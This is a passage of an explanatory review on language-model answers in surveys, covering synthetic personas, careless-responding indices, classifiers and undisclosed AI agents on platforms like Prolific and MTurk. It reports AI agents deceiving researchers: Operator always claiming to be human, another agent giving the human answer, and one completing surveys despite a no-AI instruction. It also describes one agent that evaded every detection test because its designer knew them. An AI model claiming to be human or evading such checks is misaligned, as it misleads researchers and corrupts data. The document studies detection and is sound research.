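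Song and Hong also generated answers for 200 of the personas three times. The variance of a persona's answers to the same item was only 34% to 38% of what the Rasch model implied for people, which explains much of the low infit. An answer can differ from the prediction because it changes between attempts, or because the persona's usual answer is slightly higher or lower than predicted. If changes between attempts contribute about 0.36 to infit, differences in the usual answer contribute roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on the 12 items. This is an approximation, because the two results come from different sets of answers.

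The excessive regularity was visible only when the synthetic answers were compared with human norms. When Song and Hong instead estimated the items' difficulties from the synthetic answers, infit was no longer low, but the difficulties were much further apart. Less noisy answers stretch a Rasch scale because its unit depends on the amount of noise. A researcher who takes the norms from a synthetic sample can therefore miss the excessive regularity.

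The long-string index would have been misleading in this survey, because it would have flagged more than twice as large a share of the people as of the synthetic respondents. About 14% of people answered "not at all" to all seven computer items, and about 11% answered "very much" to all seven. The items are all keyed in the same direction, so many of these people were probably answering honestly, such as those who never use a computer. Among the synthetic respondents, 11% answered "very much" to all seven items and none answered "not at all" to all seven.

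Even direct information about the persona did not fully correct this. When told that the person had not used the internet for a month, gpt-oss-120b chose "not at all" for 17% of the computer items and the next option up for 75%. People in the same situation chose "not at all" for 78%.

### One-sided cut-offs

Most careless-responding indices look for too much inconsistency, so a sheet that is too regular passes easily.

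| Index | Usually suspicious | Typical result for an overly regular sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Psychometric synonyms, even-odd consistency | Low | High |
| Pair gap, Guttman errors, infit | High | Low |
| lz | Low | High |
| Mahalanobis distance | High | Low, if the answers stay close to the average |
| Response variability | Low or high, depending on the researcher | Often low |
| Long-string index | High | Depends on the keying and on the person's level |

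A two-sided cut-off also flags values that are too good. For infit, Song and Hong used a lower limit of 0.70 and an upper limit of 1.30. Adding a lower limit without wrongly flagging more careful people requires raising the upper limit, which can miss some inconsistent respondents. Suppose an inconsistency index is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among careful people, and a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 among synthetic respondents. A single upper cut-off of 1.64 wrongly flags 5% of careful people and catches essentially no synthetic respondents. Cut-offs at −1.96 and +1.96 also flag 5% of careful people but catch about 18% of synthetic respondents.

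In a sample of 1,000 with 50 synthetic respondents, the lower cut-off would flag about nine synthetic respondents and 24 careful people, so almost three quarters of those flags would be wrong. Moving the upper cut-off from 1.64 to 1.96 would also miss more careless people. A lower limit makes sense when the researcher has good reason to expect overly regular answers, but a low value is weak evidence against any one respondent. Song and Hong likewise describe low infit as a sign that a sample differs from people, not as a detector of synthetic answers.

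Their infit values also describe items, while careless-responding indices describe people. Item infit sums the squared differences between actual and predicted answers for one item across all respondents, and person infit sums them for one respondent across all items. Suppose ten respondents answer several items, and the expected variance is the same everywhere. If nine of them have an infit of 0.4 on every item and the tenth has 2.4, every item has an infit of (9 × 0.4 + 2.4) / 10 = 0.6. All the items look too predictable, although one respondent is very erratic. The low values for 12 items suggest that most of the synthetic respondents were too regular, but they can't show which ones.

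Some problems are visible only in the sample as a whole. If the 1,300 synthetic respondents had behaved like the people they were meant to represent, about 185 of them would have answered "not at all" to all seven computer items. A single respondent who didn't answer this way would not look odd.

### What a trained classifier measures

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained two standard classifiers for each model to distinguish its answer sheets from people's, using labelled sheets, and tested them on held-out sheets. The median AUC was 0.99, and the lowest for any model was 0.97. Even for MiniMax M3, whose answers were the most similar to people's overall, the AUC was 0.98.

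This result does not validate the traditional indices, because a classifier can reach a high AUC without relying on unusual runs or contradictions. An index such as the longest run or the pair gap measures one feature that researchers chose in advance, while a classifier can use any difference between the two groups, including differences in how they answer particular items. Suppose a model's average answer differs from people's by only 0.4 standard deviations on each item. One item gives an AUC of about 0.61, but combining 68 unrelated items gives 0.99, even if both groups are equally consistent. Real items are correlated, which reduces the gain from combining them.

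The averages for response variability don't show how well that index would work either. Averages of 0.79 and 1.19 would give an AUC of about 0.87 if the standard deviation were 0.25 in both groups, but only 0.71 if it were 0.5. To validate an index, researchers would have to calculate it for every sheet and report its AUC. They would also need to test it on other questionnaires, because a classifier trained on these 68 items may rely on patterns specific to Lithuanian employees. Someone looking for undisclosed model answers in a new survey would usually have no labelled examples to train on.

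The classifiers could not distinguish the copula's answer sheets from people's (AUC 0.39, where 0.5 is chance), though the copula had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the same 263 people. No respondent filled in these sheets, but they would probably get ordinary scores on most consistency indices because they reproduce people's answer frequencies and the correlations between items. A sheet that looks human therefore does not necessarily express anyone's opinion.

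### Whose opinion a consistent persona expresses

A persona's consistent answers could come from the real person's views, from what the model associates with such a person, or from the model's own tendencies. Suchecki and Florès compared these possibilities using 15 attitude questions that both their 14,000 synthetic respondents and the matching survey participants answered. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini.

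The information in the personas explained 19% of the differences between people's answers, but 70% of those between Gemini's and 73% of those between GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Repeating the questions did not restore the missing individual differences, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation that the persona leaves unexplained in people.

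The synthetic answers correlated more strongly with the estimated typical answer of people with the same profile than with the actual person's answer. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.28 for Gemini, and 0.55 and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

The low correlation with the real person is partly unavoidable. If a profile explains 19% of the variance, even a perfect estimate of the typical answer correlates with people's own answers at only √0.19, or about 0.44. A synthetic answer that correlates at 0.59 with the typical answer, and carries no other information about the person, should correlate with that person's answer at about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26. Gemini's 0.28 is only slightly higher, so its answers seem to capture little about the individuals beyond what was typical of their profiles. Its estimates of the typical answers were also only moderately accurate.

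Models also give some parts of a profile too much weight. In the August study, employees rated how relevant recent changes at work were to them. Across all 263 employees, this rating correlated at −0.14 with agreement that "I don't like changes". In the models' answers, the average correlation was −0.72. The models' answers to this item hardly correlated with those of the employees they imitated (0.05 on average). One 29-year-old employee rated the changes as highly relevant but answered 4 to "I don't like changes", the strongest dislike of change among the 30 employees in this test. Gemini 3 Flash answered 2 for her in 19 of 20 runs and 1 in the other.

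These answers are stable when a researcher repeats the question. Over 20 runs, the median reliability of the models' scale scores was 0.87, higher than the published average of 0.78 for people. But every run used the same employee profile. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the employee's position, from manager to non-manager or the reverse, the scores moved by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations. As in *MindShift*, the models' answers followed the role. The size of the change was also sensible, since the actual difference between managers and other employees was 0.46 standard deviations.

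A different description also shows a weakness of using consistency to measure accuracy. *Probable but Not Valid* used each model's 20 repeated answers for an employee to forecast that employee's real answers. For all 31 models in this test, the forecast was worse than one that pooled the model's answers for all the employees and ignored the individual profiles. One reason is that the repeated answers were too similar, which made the forecast overconfident. The profiles also contained very little information about how people answer. A statistical model fitted to 163 other employees improved its forecasts by only 1% when it used the profiles, so most of what consistently distinguished one synthetic employee from another could not have come from the real employees.

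## Model answers in real online surveys

Unlike researchers who create synthetic respondents, those who run ordinary online surveys do not know which answers came from a language model. Many of these surveys recruit through platforms like Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pay people small sums to fill in questionnaires. Participants who have a language model answer for them have little reason to mention it.

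Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three situations. A person may ask a chatbot for help with some answers, or may give a survey link to an agent, a program in which a language model operates the browser, and let it answer everything. In the third, agents take surveys on a platform with no human involved.

### Attention checks

An attention check is a survey item with only one acceptable answer, such as an item that tells respondents to choose "Neutral". Agents almost never fail these checks. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, ran 20 different checks, 300 times each, on an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025), in *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, had OpenAI's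 browser agent Operator complete a survey 100 times, and it passed every attention check.

Small models can also pass attention checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested agents based on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The survey had one attention check on its text page and one on its image page, and all three models passed both in 100% of completed runs, which are the only runs a survey researcher would normally analyse. This figure excludes a final check that asked respondents whether they were an AI.

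These results are unsurprising, because attention checks test whether the respondent has taken in the text, and a language model processes all of it. Filtering a sample with these checks can even slightly raise the share of model answers. Suppose 1,000 respondents include 10 agents, which all pass, and 11% of the people fail, as in Ertuna and colleagues' student sample. Removing those who fail leaves about 881 people and the 10 agents, so the agents' share rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. The checks are still useful against careless people, but Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, argues that researchers can no longer assume that careful, coherent answers are good data.

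### Consistency between answers

Westwood's agent also completed three psychological questionnaires and handled reverse-keyed items correctly. Cronbach's alpha was 0.99 for Need for Cognition, which measures how much someone enjoys thinking, and between 0.57 and 0.86 for the Big Five traits. It was only 0.49 for Need for Chaos, probably because the agent's personas hardly differed, not because their answers were contradictory. The average score was 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, so at least 86% of the answers must have been 1s. The long-string index might flag these answers, but it would also flag a peaceful person who honestly rejected every statement.

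Martherus and colleagues asked for age, number of children and income twice, in slightly different ways. When the prompt included a demographic profile, Operator's two answers agreed in 99% to 100% of surveys. Without one, they agreed in 28% of surveys for age, 72% for children and 78% for income. A consistency check can therefore catch some agents, depending on what the user included in the prompt.

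Other signs appear only when a researcher compares many completed surveys. More than 80% of Operator's answers about where it lived used one of three famous ZIP codes, such as 90210 in Beverly Hills, though any one of these answers would look normal. *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys* (2026) also found that suspected bots tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale, as synthetic respondents do, but these bots may not have been language models.

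There is little direct evidence on how well careless-responding indices detect undeclared model answers. Martherus and colleagues did not test the long-string index or Mahalanobis distance, and they had no human answers for comparison. Most of the better evidence is about how respondents enter their answers.

### Typing, pasting and admitting to AI use

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a privacy survey with 250 paid participants in summer 2025 and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. The researchers flagged participants as suspected chatbot users if they both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, these criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, but it is not known how many of the flags were correct.

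The suspected chatbot users took longer than the other participants, with a median of about 607 seconds compared with 372, though the difference was not statistically significant. A cut-off for fast answers, a traditional check, would therefore have missed many of them. They also did worse on another traditional check, a multiple-choice comprehension question, which 67.4% answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Three commercial chatbots got this question right, so Xu and Malkin suggest that people used chatbots for the open questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, a careless-responding index could flag these participants because of their own answers, not the model's.

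The difference in comprehension, however, could reflect the platform as much as chatbot use. The percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, compared with eight of the 153 other participants.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) had a better basis for comparison in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they also gave their survey to 211 people in person. They tried 12 ways of detecting agents and kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did, which did not include the attention check. The most effective test, a record of typing, flagged every commercial agent that worked without human help and none of the 211 people. Together, the five tests flagged 2.4% of the people.

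The tests never detected one agent, whose designer knew them in advance. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. The tests may also miss people who only consult a chatbot, since they still fill in the survey themselves.

Some agents disclose AI use. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity in 270 attempts to complete their survey. Google's Gemini agent refused every time. The other two completed 63 surveys and reported using AI in 61. When Xu and Malkin asked participants not to use AI, Anthropic's Claude agent refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 surveys.

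Asking respondents whether they are human is easy but does not guarantee honest answers. Operator always claimed to be human, although its prompts did not tell it to. Westwood's agent also gave the human answer every time a question asked people and language models to respond differently.

### How common model answers are

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured AI use more directly than most studies, which infer it from indirect signs in a single survey. They matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers to records of 712,930 survey submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. A model then classified the chats that took place during a survey. ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%).

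Of the workers, 68.4% had received help from ChatGPT at least once, but 21 workers accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even these workers had ChatGPT's help with only about 5.5% of their submissions. The rate of assistance showed no detectable trend over the period.

The figure for all AI use could be higher or lower. All the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the estimate, but 76.5% also used other chatbots, and the researchers did not collect those histories. The classifier agreed well but not perfectly with a human reader. The data end only a few months after browser agents became widely available.

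In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for agents among 5,200 respondents. Prolific funded the study and created the detection tool it used, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The table shows how much the estimates depend on what researchers count.

| Study | What it counts | MTurk | Other platforms |
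|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitted AI use | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for agents | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 19.6% |
| Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues | Detected agents | 11% to 16% | 1% or less |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Visible help from ChatGPT | – | 1% (Prolific) |

The 8% is only four people out of 50. The 6% does not differ significantly from the 2.4% among people tested in person. On MTurk, the detected respondents in Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues' study looked more like older, simpler bots than language models. Copying and pasting alone is an even less reliable sign. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but people also do this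 for other reasons.

### Closed answers and the platform's detector

In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 52.6% of the assisted submissions included help with a closed answer, such as a choice, a rating or an exact number. This category includes Likert items, but Sehgal and colleagues did not count them separately. Prolific's detector for AI-written text covers only open questions, so it could not check these answers.

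Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, wrote in an open letter that the company introduced a separate check for non-human behaviour on every question in February 2026. This should help detect agents, but both checks may miss someone who reads a suggested rating in ChatGPT and then clicks on it in the survey, because that person behaves like any other participant.

Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Where the instructions clearly prohibited AI, they approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision. Some researchers may still have noticed the assistance, because they can pay a participant and exclude the answers.

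Careless-responding indices would have trouble with many of these submissions. In 40% of them, the worker sent ChatGPT only one message. In the rest, the messages typically spanned 29% of the time spent on the survey. An index for the whole questionnaire would therefore be based mostly on the worker's own answers.

### Is this an existential threat?

Westwood warned of a potential existential threat to online survey research, while Sehgal and colleagues concluded that AI assistance does not currently pose one. The two claims are largely compatible. Westwood showed what an agent could do and acknowledged that nobody had precisely measured how often it happened. Sehgal and colleagues measured how often people used ChatGPT, but not how often agents completed surveys on their own.

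Rothschild and colleagues object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping a platform account undetected, which Westwood did not test. The objection is reasonable, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

A low rate can still matter if the model answers are all biased in the same direction. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 biased respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. Each poll had about 1,600 respondents, so one per cent is 16 people. But the workers in the donated histories had no common political aim, so their answers would be unlikely to change the leader in a close poll. For ordinary research, Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10% assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. If the loss is proportional, 1% assistance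 would reduce it only to about 0.396.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Rare model answers are also hard to remove without losing many human ones. Let π be the share of submissions with model answers, s the share of these that a check flags (its sensitivity), and f the share of human submissions that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is:

correct flags = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

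Suppose a check flags 80% of submissions with model answers and 5% of human submissions. If 1% of 10,000 submissions have model answers, the check flags 80 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 80 of the 575 flags, about 14%, are correct. The table applies the same check to some of the other rates.

| Share with model answers | Correct flags per 10,000 | Wrong flags per 10,000 | Flags that are correct |
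|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (all submissions in the donated histories) | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 5.5% (the 21 workers with most assistance) | 440 | 473 | 48% |
| 16% (highest rate of detected agents on MTurk) | 1,280 | 420 | 75% |
| 41% (MTurk workers who failed a test for agents) | 3,280 | 295 | 92% |

The 80% sensitivity is an assumption, and it is probably too high for an index based on contradictions, since agents produce few of them. Reducing false positives would help more than raising sensitivity. At a prevalence of 1%, if a check flagged every model submission and 2.4% of human ones, the rate Zhang and colleagues found for their five tests, about 30% of its flags would be correct.

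Combining different kinds of evidence works better. If a second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 72% of the submissions flagged by both would contain model answers, though requiring both flags would miss 36% of the model submissions. Two consistency indices would not have independent errors, because the same odd answers can trigger both. The errors of an index and a typing record might be closer to independent.

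Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many surveys. Without the 21 workers who had the most assistance, the overall rate would have fallen from 1.00% to 0.40%. But the researchers identified these 21 from the workers' private chats, which a platform would not normally have.

### Detection and opinions

A correct flag shows that a model probably produced an answer, but it doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer again. For example, Operator pasted its written answers whether or not its prompt included a profile, so a paste record could identify it in both cases. But its two answers about age agreed in every survey with a profile and in only 28% of surveys without one.

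Even the consistent answers described an invented person's age, children and income. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an agent can answer a survey about shampoo coherently without ever having used any. Such a respondent does not belong in a study of people's experiences with shampoo. It is a separate question whether the model would take the same position on a political or moral issue if the wording changed, and researchers cannot tell that from its typing or its attention-check score.
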